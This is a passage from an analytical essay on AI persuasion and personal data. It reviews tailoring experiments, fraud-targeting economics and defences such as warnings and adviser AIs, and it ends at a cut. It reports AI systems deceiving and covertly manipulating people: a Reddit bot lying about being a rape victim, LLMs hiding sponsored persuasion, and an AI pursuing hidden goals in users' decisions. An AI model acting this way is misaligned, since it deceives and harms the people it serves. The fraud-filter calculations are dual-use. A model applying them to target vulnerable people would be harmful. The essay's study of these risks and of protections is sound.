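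| Share of variance in effects explained | Standard deviation of 1 point | Standard deviation of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 100% | 4.8 | 8.3 |

Even perfect predictions add less than 2 points if people differ little in how a message affects them. The gain from a given weak predictor triples if they differ more. The 34% from Talk2AI doesn't belong in the left-hand column because it concerns reported change, not the effects of a message.

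The gain is larger when persuadability is concentrated in a few people. In the earlier example of a message that moves one person in ten by 30 points and nobody else, a list on which 20% of people are movable would double the average effect from 3 points to 6. By contrast, a list with ten times the usual share of bereaved shoppers produced only 29% more purchases. Someone assessing a finding therefore needs to know how strongly both the persuadable group and everyone else respond.

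Selection also reduces the number of people a persuader reaches. The company would gain about 3,100 purchases by showing its recommendation to all 100,000 users, but only 160 by showing it just to the 2,000 who are bereaved. Showing a recommendation costs the company almost nothing, so if it only wanted to sell more, it would show it to everyone. Selection is more valuable to a charity that pays canvassers by the hour, or to a fraudster who risks getting caught with every attempt. AI could reduce the value of knowing whom to contact by making each conversation cheaper, unless getting people's attention remains expensive.

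## Measuring the gain from tailoring the message

If AI makes conversations nearly free, a persuader can contact everyone, and the main remaining use for personal data is deciding what each person hears. Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages, which is separate from how persuadable they are.

### The best single message as the baseline

Suppose a charity can send letter A, about the children it helps, or letter B, about how carefully it spends money. Half the recipients are over 50. The table gives invented figures for how many points each letter adds to people's willingness to donate, on a 100-point scale.

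| Letter | Over 50 | Under 50 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 5.0 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Whichever suits the recipient's age | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

Tailoring the letter to age gains 5.5 points over sending nothing, 2.5 over sending everyone the wrong letter for their age, 1.25 over choosing letters at random, and 0.5 over sending everyone letter A. All four figures are accurate, but only the last measures the gain from knowing people's ages, because the charity could have sent everyone letter A without knowing anything about them.

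If $\tau_m(x)$ is the effect of message $m$ on people with characteristics $x$, the gain from perfect tailoring is

$$E\left[\max_m \tau_m(X)\right] - \max_m E\left[\tau_m(X)\right].$$

The first term is the average effect when each kind of person gets the message that works best on them. The second is the average effect when everyone gets the single message that works best overall. The difference is zero if the same message works best on everyone, however much people vary in persuadability. A persuader who misjudges which message works best on whom can do worse than by sending everyone the best single message.

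Many experiments use an easier baseline. For example, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites one in which personalised conversations with a chatbot raised charitable donations compared with conversations about an unrelated topic. That is evidence that the conversations worked, but an unpersonalised appeal might have worked just as well.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

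In 2017, the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues published the experiments that did most to make tailoring famous, which used Facebook advertisements that reached over 3.5 million people. As *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* explains, they predicted users' personalities, focusing on extraversion and openness to experience, and matched the advertisements to them. Matched advertisements led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

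In 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook doesn't deliver advertisements at random. Its software shows each one to the users most likely to respond, so the people who saw a matched advertisement may have differed from those who saw a mismatched one. Matz and colleagues replied that the software was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but only random assignment could settle the question. Part of the reported gain could also be harm from the mismatched advertisements, like the charity's 2.5 points.

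Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, became notorious for a similar idea. According to a *Guardian* investigation cited in *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical Psychological Science's "Nuclear Bomb" Moment?*, the firm and its parent company took data from Facebook and built psychological profiles of 230 million Americans.

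It is unknown whether the resulting advertisements changed anyone's vote. The firm would have had to withhold them from a random group of voters, as Acronym later did with its own, or show that group generic ones to find out. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The scandal is good evidence of what a company may do with people's data, but not of how well tailoring works.

### Choosing among ready-made advertisements

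Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, compared tailoring with the best single message. They first showed more than 23,000 Americans either basic information about a policy or one of many video ads about it. The ads either supported an immigration bill, the US Citizenship Act of 2021, or opposed a universal basic income. They then used a machine-learning model to predict from the responses which ad would work best on which people.

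The researchers then randomly assigned over 5,000 new participants to see basic information, a random advertisement, the advertisement with the best average result, or the one the model chose for them. According to MIT News's *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, the model's choices were about 70% more persuasive than the best single advertisement.

That advantage came mainly from immigration. On that issue, the tailored choices were more than twice as persuasive as the best single advertisement, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the research. Tailoring to one characteristic, such as party affiliation, worked as well as tailoring to several. A campaign copying this method would therefore need little personal data, but it would first need to test its advertisements on thousands of people.

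In a second experiment, Tappin and colleagues used the model to choose which issue to raise with each person. This strategy worked better than showing people advertisements at random, but no better than showing everyone the same pretested one. A study that compared it only with random advertisements would have reported a success for tailoring.

In an October 2020 experiment reported in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa showed 1,416 people one of five real anti-Biden advertisements at random, then used their answers to choose an advertisement for each of 845 others. The experiment compared tailoring only with random assignment. Tailoring had no detectable effect on average. Among the 586 people who supported neither party and hadn't yet voted, it raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and cut the share intending to vote for him by 7.1 points. The random group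 took the survey before the tailored group, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised, though the switch took less than an hour.

Jacobs-Harukawa separates two sources of improvement: "better advertisements", which comes from showing the strongest advertisements more often, and "better allocations", which comes from matching advertisements to people. Matching accounted for 98% of the effect on unaligned voters, but the advantage of tailoring over the best single advertisement could still be much smaller than that share suggests. In the charity example, half of the recipients get each letter whether the charity tailors or chooses at random, so this method would count the whole 1.25-point gain as matching. But sending letter A to everyone would achieve 0.75 points of that gain.

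A simple calculation shows why the baseline matters so much. Suppose a campaign has five advertisements that work equally well on average. Each person's response to each advertisement varies independently around that average with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a model's predictions explain 10% of the variance. The highest of five draws from a standard normal curve averages 1.163, so giving each person the advertisement with the highest prediction adds

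$$1.163 \times \sqrt{0.10} \times 1 \approx 0.37 \text{ points}.$$

If one advertisement is a full point better than the others on average, tailoring adds less than 0.01 points over showing that advertisement to everyone, because predictions this weak almost never justify showing someone a different one.

### Messages written by AI

An LLM can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from existing ones. Hackenburg and Margetts tested such messages in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). They gave GPT-4 up to nine demographic and political details about each participant and had it write a 200-word argument on one of four policies. Some participants got a message written for their real details, some got one written for the wrong details, and a third group all got the same untailored message.

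The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.83 points, the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12 and the untailored one by 6.20. Overall, tailoring didn't help, but it may not have hurt, since the 1.37-point gap between tailored and untailored messages could easily be due to chance ($p=0.226$). On sanctions against China, tailored messages clearly did worse than the untailored one (7.29 points versus 11.94). Each extra detail about a person added 0.13 points on average, but this was also indistinguishable from zero.

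Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what people in a given group believe, or treated them all as typical members of it. Another disadvantage of writing a new message for each person is that these messages are untested, whereas a campaign can test a single message many times before using it.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on the role of teachers' political views in schools (1,819). The messages moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. Those tailored to the individual did no better than a generic message, and conversation did little better than a generic message.

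The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a gain of 1 point, even though that would be a quarter to two fifths of the whole effect. Argyle and colleagues also had an AI summarise the core argument of each message, and found that the generic and tailored versions made largely the same arguments in different words. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the value of personalising the presentation than against the value of finding the one argument that would change a particular person's mind.

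Studies that match messages to personality have been more favourable to tailoring. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, report studies with a total of 1,788 participants in which messages ChatGPT wrote for people's psychological profiles had more influence than unpersonalised ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports consistent but "rather small" benefits from matching political advertisements to personality. It estimates that a perfect match would lead 2,490 more people in every 100,000 to rate an advertisement above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale than a typical mismatch would.

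People can call an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds, so the 2,490 figure isn't a count of changed votes. The baseline is again a mismatched advertisement. The psychologist Tom Stafford points out in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that the differences between the advertisements in this research were far larger than the gain from matching. As in the calculation with five advertisements, a campaign would probably gain more from finding its best advertisement than from matching. But where matching does help, the benefit may be hard to remove. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings didn't cancel it.

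Caffier and colleagues tested tailoring with real money. In two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans, participants read a short appeal for each of six cancer charities and could then divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were tailored to a very different person, and some were generic. Tailoring increased donations in the second experiment. In the first, the clearer result was that appeals tailored to a different person did worse.

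Personal data may be more useful for turning people against a policy than for persuading them to support it. LSE Impact Blog (2025) describes research on climate policy in which individually targeted messages weren't unusually persuasive. But support for climate protection fell more sharply among people who saw messages that the researchers had predicted they would dislike. Someone who wants to divide people could use this.

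### Conversations with AI

The most widely cited evidence for tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people each had a short online debate with another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned everyone a side and gave half of the opponents the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

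People who debated a GPT-4 that had their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without it. When the two weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. But this comparison changes both the opponent and the access to personal data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% as confirmation that personalisation is a "decisive factor", although much of the increase may come from replacing a human with GPT-4.

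GPT-4 without personal data had 21.9% higher odds than the human, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing the odds ratio with personal data (1.812) by the one without (1.219) gives about 1.49, so personal data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. At that ratio, the personalised version would be ahead of the plain one about 60% of the time when they differed. The p-value of 0.04 for this comparison implies a plausible range from just over 50% to about 68%, where 50% would mean no advantage. Human debaters given the same data showed no detectable gain.

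The experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, was far larger. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the models:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons for it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations labelled with participants' opinions and nine demographic and political details.
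- They trained a separate model on the same kinds of information to predict which reply would persuade a given person most, and used it to choose among candidate replies.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. For comparison, telling a model to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.34 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60, or 27% more. Telling it to reframe the issue in terms of people's moral values, which sounds like a form of tailoring, moved people less than the basic instruction did.

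Training made an even larger difference, increasing persuasiveness by up to 51%. The most effective method generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a model trained on 56,283 conversations to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. Some of this gain could come from tailoring, because the method chose each reply based on what the person had already written. But it needed no information about the person from outside the conversation.

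The study by Lin and colleagues on persuading voters shows how an analysis without a control group can mislead. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that an analysis of the study's first three experiments identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but everyone in those experiments had talked to a personalised chatbot. When a fourth experiment included a group without personalisation, there was no significant difference between the groups.

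### Experiments from 2026

Yazan and colleagues tested personalisation on a question nobody had an opinion about. Their 407 participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and decided whether to approve the budget experts had recommended for the project's risks. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. It always used the same counterarguments, but for some participants it explained them using the person's job, studies or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis.

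The neutral assistant without personal context was the most persuasive, as measured by the change in people's confidence. Adding either personal context or warmth made the assistant less persuasive, while adding both left it about as persuasive as adding neither. But most people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, whichever assistant they talked to.

The personal details had nothing to do with floods, and the assistant announced that it was using them. A keen gardener may find it odd to hear a sensor failure explained in terms of tomatoes. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that personalizing a message always helps, but it doesn't test information that bears on the decision.

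Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, came closer to testing that. They had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. The AI could adapt its style to the person's personality, fit its arguments to their demographics and values, do both, or do neither. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same.

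Fitting the arguments to the person raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and moved rankings towards the AI's recommendation. With 120 people in each group, the plausible range for the 24-point increase is about 12 to 36 points. Matching the AI's style to people's personalities had no reliable effect on their rankings. People noticed the personalised arguments and felt more influenced by them, but didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. A company that monitored only those two ratings would therefore miss the change in its users' decisions.

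This is the best recent evidence that tailoring can matter. But the researchers chose stocks that were about equally attractive, so a little persuasion could change their ranking. The generic arguments also hadn't been picked as the best in a pretest, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

Bodily signals are a newer kind of personal data. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and talk to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size. Participants learned that it did only halfway through the study. Across the whole study, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had these signals, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 1.07.

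However, the chatbot also received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and the comparison version did not. The extra persuasion could have come from the instructions, the signals or the combination. A better comparison would keep the instructions and give the chatbot another person's heartbeat data.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in what the AI knew, what the researchers compared it with and what they measured.

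| Experiment | What the AI knew | Comparison | Outcome | Gain from personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine demographic and political details | One untailored message | Opinion on a policy | None detected |
| Argyle and colleagues | Personal traits and beliefs | A generic message | Opinion on a policy | None detected |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political details | GPT-4 without the details | Agreement after a debate | Ahead about 60% of the time |
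| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other details | Conversation without the data | Opinion on a policy | 0.43 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | Demographic details and values | The same advice with generic framing | Ranking of stocks | 24 points more people reconsidered |
| Yazan and colleagues | Job, studies and hobbies | The same arguments without personal context | Confidence in experts | Negative when the tone was neutral |

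Chance accounts for some of the conflict. Salvi and colleagues ran only 150 debates with each version of GPT-4, and small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect. Their data are consistent with a true advantage close to zero. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and opinions aren't measured beforehand, an experiment would need about 53,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. Measuring opinions beforehand reduces that number, but it would still be above 150.

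How much the AI could write may also affect the gain from tailoring. In the debates, GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to pick an argument. In the British experiment, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation on average when told to use information. If that many claims usually include the argument that suits the listener, tailoring should help most when messages are short. The evidence for this is mixed, because tailoring didn't help with the 200-word messages on policy. An experiment that varied both message length and the use of personal data would be a better test.

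A chatbot with no profile of a user also learns a good deal about them during the conversation, such as when they write "I can't afford it" or "my father had the same operation". The 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to that information, not the value of knowing anything about the person. A profile should be more useful in an advertisement, where there is no conversation to learn from, but the results for advertisements and single messages are no more consistent.

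The most promising explanation for the differences is that the personal information was more relevant to some decisions than to others. A person's values and circumstances are relevant to how much investment risk to take, but a hobby is irrelevant to a decision about a flood barrier. Party affiliation is relevant to immigration, which may be why one characteristic was enough in Tappin and colleagues' study. But this explanation comes from comparing separate experiments after the fact, and no one has varied relevance while keeping everything else the same.

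### What researchers have not tested

Most of these experiments gave the AI a few facts that people had just entered in a survey. In a covert experiment on Reddit, an AI inferred traits from people's posts, but it still learned much less about them than a personal assistant could over a year. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an assistant that remembers someone for months becomes better at persuading them of something its operator has chosen.

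*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether remembering a person makes an AI more persuasive. Researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, one had a profile based on a long survey, and one had neither. Many of the changes in how people saw the AI came from repeated use, not personalisation, but the personalised versions did affect how people sought advice and shared information. The researchers didn't ask the AI to persuade anyone of a fixed position, and five days may be too short for it to learn which arguments persuade a person.

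*MERIT* (2026) describes a persuasive agent for conversations that recur over several years. It keeps separate records of what was discussed, how receptive the person was, which strategies worked and what the person conceded. In effect, such an agent would run a long series of small experiments on one person. If people differ in ways that age and party don't capture, these experiments could reveal far more than a demographic profile. However, the agent would need enough attempts to distinguish a real pattern from luck.

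There is also little evidence on tailoring to weaknesses such as grief, loneliness or debt, because researchers have mostly used demographics, politics, personality and values. Sabour and colleagues studied manipulation, but every version of their model had the participant's personality scores, so they couldn't measure what the scores added. Newer models may be better at using such information, but they may also write better generic messages, which would leave less to gain from tailoring.

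The company could test this by randomly giving half of its bereaved users its best general recommendation and the other half one written for people in mourning. It has about 2,000 such users in a month. If 28% of them buy after the general recommendation, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if tailoring added at least 5.6 percentage points. The general recommendation's whole effect on this group is about 8 points, so with a month of data the company could reliably detect only a very large benefit from tailoring.

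## Weighing exploitation against protection

In Ohio, better targeting of canvassing may have helped a campaign win over about three more people per 100 conversations. That gain would rarely decide an election, but the same gain for a scammer would mean three more people losing their savings, a serious harm at any scale. So how much a persuadability finding matters depends on how much harm each success does and how many people the finding would help protect.

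### Setting out the comparison

Suppose a finding lets exploiters succeed with $E$ more people than they would have without it, and lets protectors save $P$ more people. If each success does harm $H$, and the protective measures cost $K$ in money and inconvenience, releasing the finding does more good than harm when

$$PH - K > EH.$$

Suppose fraudsters use the finding about bereaved people to cheat 50 more of them out of £2,000 each, a harm of £100,000. Banks use it to decide which transfers to delay, which stops 100 such frauds, worth £200,000, but causes honest customers £60,000 worth of trouble. Releasing the finding then has a net benefit of £40,000. If the banks stop only 70 frauds, there is a net loss of £20,000.

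Both $E$ and $P$ count only what publishing the finding adds. The company can switch off its own recommendations to bereaved users without telling anyone, so that benefit is not a reason to publish. Both values depend on what banks, charities and other companies would do with the finding.

A finding that is almost useless to a campaign can be valuable to a fraudster. If a campaign wins three more voters per 100 conversations, it needs 100,000 conversations to gain 3,000 votes, and its rival can read the same publication. A fraudster who gets three more victims per 100 conversations, at £2,000 each, makes an extra £6,000 from those 100 conversations, and each victim loses £2,000 however few others there are.

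### Why fraudsters filter

Most people a fraudster talks to will never pay, and talking to them takes time. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, built a model around this cost. A share $d$ of the population would pay if the fraudster pursued them, for a net gain of $G$ each. Everyone else costs the fraudster $C$ in wasted effort. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

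$$d > \frac{C}{G+C}.$$

If 1 person in 100 would pay, the gain from each has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure. When victims are rarer than that, the fraudster needs a filter. If the filter lets through a share $t$ of the people who would pay and a share $f$ of those who wouldn't, the average return per person in the population is

$$d\,t\,G - (1-d)\,f\,C.$$

A stricter filter lowers both $t$ and $f$. As potential victims get rarer, false leads use up more of the profit, so the fraudster has to be stricter and passes over more of the people who would have paid. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and the filter can tell a victim from a non-victim 90% of the time. When 10% of people would pay, the fraudster makes the most profit by pursuing 82% of those who would. When only 1% would pay, that share falls to 34%. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore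 reduces the number of actual victims about 24-fold.

Herley uses this to explain why scam emails tell such outlandish stories. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and 34% mentioned another West African country. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but the correspondence that follows is slow and expensive. An absurd story puts off people who would have seen through the scam later, and the few who still reply are the most likely to pay.

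Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails make money. Inexperienced fraudsters may copy a cheap, familiar format and mostly fail. This is a fair objection to his explanation of the emails, but filtering would still be profitable whenever false leads are expensive.

If the model is right, a persuadability finding could most help fraudsters whose victims are rare. Building an accurate filter takes many examples of people who paid, and these fraudsters have few. They also have little reason to pool their data, because they compete with each other. A company's experiment on 100,000 users could supply the missing examples, especially if the company released a program that recognises persuadable people and not just a sentence about grief.

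### What cheap conversation changes

Suppose 100 people in a population of 100,000 would each lose £2,000 to a fraudster who talked to them. A list of 1,050 people made with a persuadability finding includes 50 of those 100. The table gives the fraudster's profit, using invented costs.

| Cost to the fraudster | Contact everyone | Contact the list | What the list adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 per conversation (a person) | −£1,800,000 | £79,000 | £79,000 |
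| 10p per conversation (an AI) | £190,000 | £99,895 | Nothing |
| 10p per conversation, plus complaints | −£309,500 | £94,895 | £94,895 |

The fraud works only with the list if a person has to hold the conversations. If an AI holds them instead, the fraudster does better by ignoring the list, because it leaves out half of the people who would fall for the fraud. Twice as many people then lose their money, but the finding doesn't contribute to their losses.

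In the last row, 1 in 200 of the people who don't pay complains, and each complaint costs the fraudster £1,000 in frozen accounts and lost phone numbers. Contacting everyone then loses a lot of money, so the list becomes valuable again. At that cost per complaint, contacting everyone stops being profitable once about 1 in 525 of the people who don't pay complains. Good fraud detection therefore reduces the total harm but makes a persuadability finding more useful to the fraudsters who remain, so anyone deciding whether to release one needs to know how good detection is. Herley's model leaves out this effect because it treats the risk of arrest as negligible.

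Herley also proposes decoys, plausible targets who will never pay. In the model, when victims are already very rare, making them ten times rarer can cut the number a fraudster finds by a factor of 1,000. An AI could play thousands of decoys cheaply. But if the fraudster also uses an AI, each decoy costs the fraudster only 10p, so decoys would work best alongside another deterrent, such as complaints.

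Records of AI-assisted fraud could test this reasoning. If conversation now takes little effort and complaints are rare, fraudsters no longer need to put off doubters, and their first messages should become more believable and go to more people. If detection is their main risk, they should contact fewer people and choose them more carefully. AI may also help them choose. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Heiding and colleagues showing that LLMs can profile people from online data and write effective phishing emails (emails that trick people into handing over passwords or money). A fraudster with such a system would have less need for someone else's finding about who is most persuadable.

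### Has AI persuasion shown up in the world?

The calculations above assume that an AI can persuade people who haven't signed up for an experiment. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no sign of such persuasion in politics or on social media. Like Simon, Tadepalli thinks the main obstacle is getting people's attention, which participants in experiments volunteer. Participants also treat the AI as a trusted source by default.

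Some of Tadepalli's evidence is weak. Tadepalli cites the 2026 US midterm elections, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But many things affect elections and polling errors, and advertisements lack the back-and-forth that the experiments tested. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale measuring how far such campaigns spread, and many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is better evidence that attention is hard to get, but the report dates from early in the use of these tools.

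AI chatbots that text voters resemble the experiments more closely. One campaign got responses from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, so at that rate it would need to text almost six million people to have 100,000 conversations. Of those who responded, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli considers this unimpressive, but an hour is several times longer than a typical laboratory conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about. Even if a campaign persuades few people this way, it may still be able to search those records for persuadable voters.

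The best evidence for Tadepalli's side is a field experiment with 3,160 people. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly gave some of them a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for the secret chatbot and 21 for the open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

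This is strong evidence about politics, but I would be wrong to read it as evidence about shopping.

The effect may be small partly because users seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. A shopping assistant has an opportunity to influence purchases in every conversation. When Salvi and colleagues told their book-selling LLM to persuade people while hiding that it was doing so, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% with neutral descriptions. Hiding the persuasion made the LLM less influential, but its influence was still considerable.

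Linch points to the covert experiment on ChangeMyView, where an AI posing as ordinary users ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users for changing minds. It lied freely, in one case pretending to be a rape victim. Linch thinks the lack of ethics makes the test more realistic, since people who use AI for harm will also let it lie. But people post on that forum to hear opposing arguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention.

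Chatbots that people already consult can also be a channel for influence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video, linked to Russia, that made false accusations against a Texas Senate candidate. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then passed the accusations on to users. This is evidence that the accusations reached people, but not that they changed votes. Any conclusion may also become outdated quickly. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) accepts that AI is within the human range today but argues that it could soon exceed the best human persuaders.

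On balance, the gap between experiments and the real world is a good reason to lower estimates of what a campaign would gain from a persuadability finding, but a much weaker reason to lower estimates of what a fraudster would gain. At a response rate of 1.7%, 100,000 texts would start 1,700 conversations. A fraudster needs only a few of those to succeed, which would be too few to noticeably change an election result.

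### What a protector gains from knowing the group

In Peter Lichtenberg's survey of older Americans, the five-year fraud rate was 14% for the most depressed and socially dissatisfied, 4.1% for the rest and 4.5% overall. These rates imply that the vulnerable group made up only about 4% of the sample and about one in eight of the victims, so a bank that perfectly protected only this group would still miss about seven in eight victims.

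Whether that makes the finding useful depends on the price of protection. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers like those surveyed, and a telephone training session costs £20 per customer and prevents half of all frauds.

| Measure | Frauds prevented over five years | Cost per fraud prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Training for the 4,000 most vulnerable | 280 | £286 |
| Training for everyone | 2,250 | £890 |
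| Free warning to everyone that stops a quarter of frauds | 1,125 | Almost nothing |

Knowing which group to train cuts the cost of the training by about two thirds, but the free warning prevents four times as many frauds as the targeted training. A finding is therefore most useful for expensive protections, such as regular visits to older people or staff checks on large transfers. It adds little to a banking app warning that every customer can see. Fraudsters likewise have less need for a list of targets when conversation is cheap.

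The success rates in the table are invented, and a bank would have to replace them with results from a trial. It could randomly offer the training to half of the customers it considers vulnerable and half of the others, then compare losses. If the training prevents as many frauds per 100 customers in both groups, identifying the vulnerable customers has not helped. At the rate in Lichtenberg's survey, about 3% of the vulnerable group would report fraud each year, so the bank could detect a halving of that rate by following about 1,500 trained and 1,500 untrained customers from that group for a year. It should measure money lost rather than scores on a quiz about scams, because customers who do better on the quiz may still send money to a fraudster.

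### Defences for everyone

A protector who can easily defend everybody doesn't need to know who is vulnerable. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans before they talked politics with an AI that was trying to change their views. It warned them that people can instruct LLMs to persuade and that LLMs may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. In one of the two experiments, some people also learned which way the AI would argue, but this made no detectable difference. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

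"Half" may overstate the effect. The pooled reduction was 2.06 points on the 100-point scale, about a quarter of the 8.42-point pooled change without a warning. The two calculations give different weight to topics on which people moved a lot and those on which they moved a little. By either calculation, the warning clearly helped, and anybody can give it, including a bank or a school that has no control over the AI.

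Disclosure by the persuader can also reduce persuasion, depending on what it reveals. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent label identifying it as AI. Nearly everyone had already realised this, so the label gave them no new information. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its persuasive goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Participants also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, which gives campaigns a motive to avoid such disclosures, and fraudsters would never make them.

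The results for shopping are less encouraging. Salvi and colleagues tested a "Sponsored" label and warning, whose effect on the choice of sponsored books plausibly lies between a 12.5-point drop and a slight rise. The label could therefore have removed about a third of the effect of the LLM's persuasion, but probably not half. People may care less about a hidden motive when choosing a novel than when forming a political opinion. Carrella and colleagues also found that pop-up warnings about microtargeting failed to cancel its advantage.

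Wachowiak and colleagues tested a more active protection, a second AI that reads the conversation and privately advises the user when it suspects manipulation. Their 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI's help, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the time without the adviser and 30.4% with it, even though the adviser was a weaker model than the manipulator. The adviser helped least in the hiring decision, where the 19-point reduction could have been due to chance.

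The adviser also raised false alarms. When the first AI was honest, people made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often with the adviser than without it. In the investment task, for instance, the adviser sometimes treated sound advice about expected returns as manipulation. If 1 conversation in 100 were manipulative, then over 10,000 conversations the adviser would prevent about 35 bad decisions and cause about 850. If these decisions were equally harmful, the adviser would be worth using only where at least about one conversation in five was manipulative. If a bad decision caused by manipulation did 25 times as much harm as one caused by the adviser, one in 100 would be enough.

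The 8.6-point figure is imprecise because each condition had only about 120 honest conversations, and some of the changed decisions did no harm. For example, people who declined to share a whole folder often offered the specific files instead. Still, the calculation shows how a persuadability finding could help protect people. An adviser that is too intrusive to give to everyone might be worthwhile for people who are more affected by manipulation, or for decisions where a mistake would cost someone their savings.

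Another option is to correct people after they have been misled. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory. But a correction wouldn't recover money that a fraudster had already taken.

An average reduction of half could also mean that a defence protects half of people completely and the rest not at all. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that disclosure worked differently for people who initially supported or opposed the policy, but initial opinion is very different from grief or loneliness. The company could test this by showing a warning to a random half of its bereaved users. Protectors have less need for the finding if the warning works as well for these users as for others. If it fails for them, the finding has identified people who need other help.

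### Costs to the group itself

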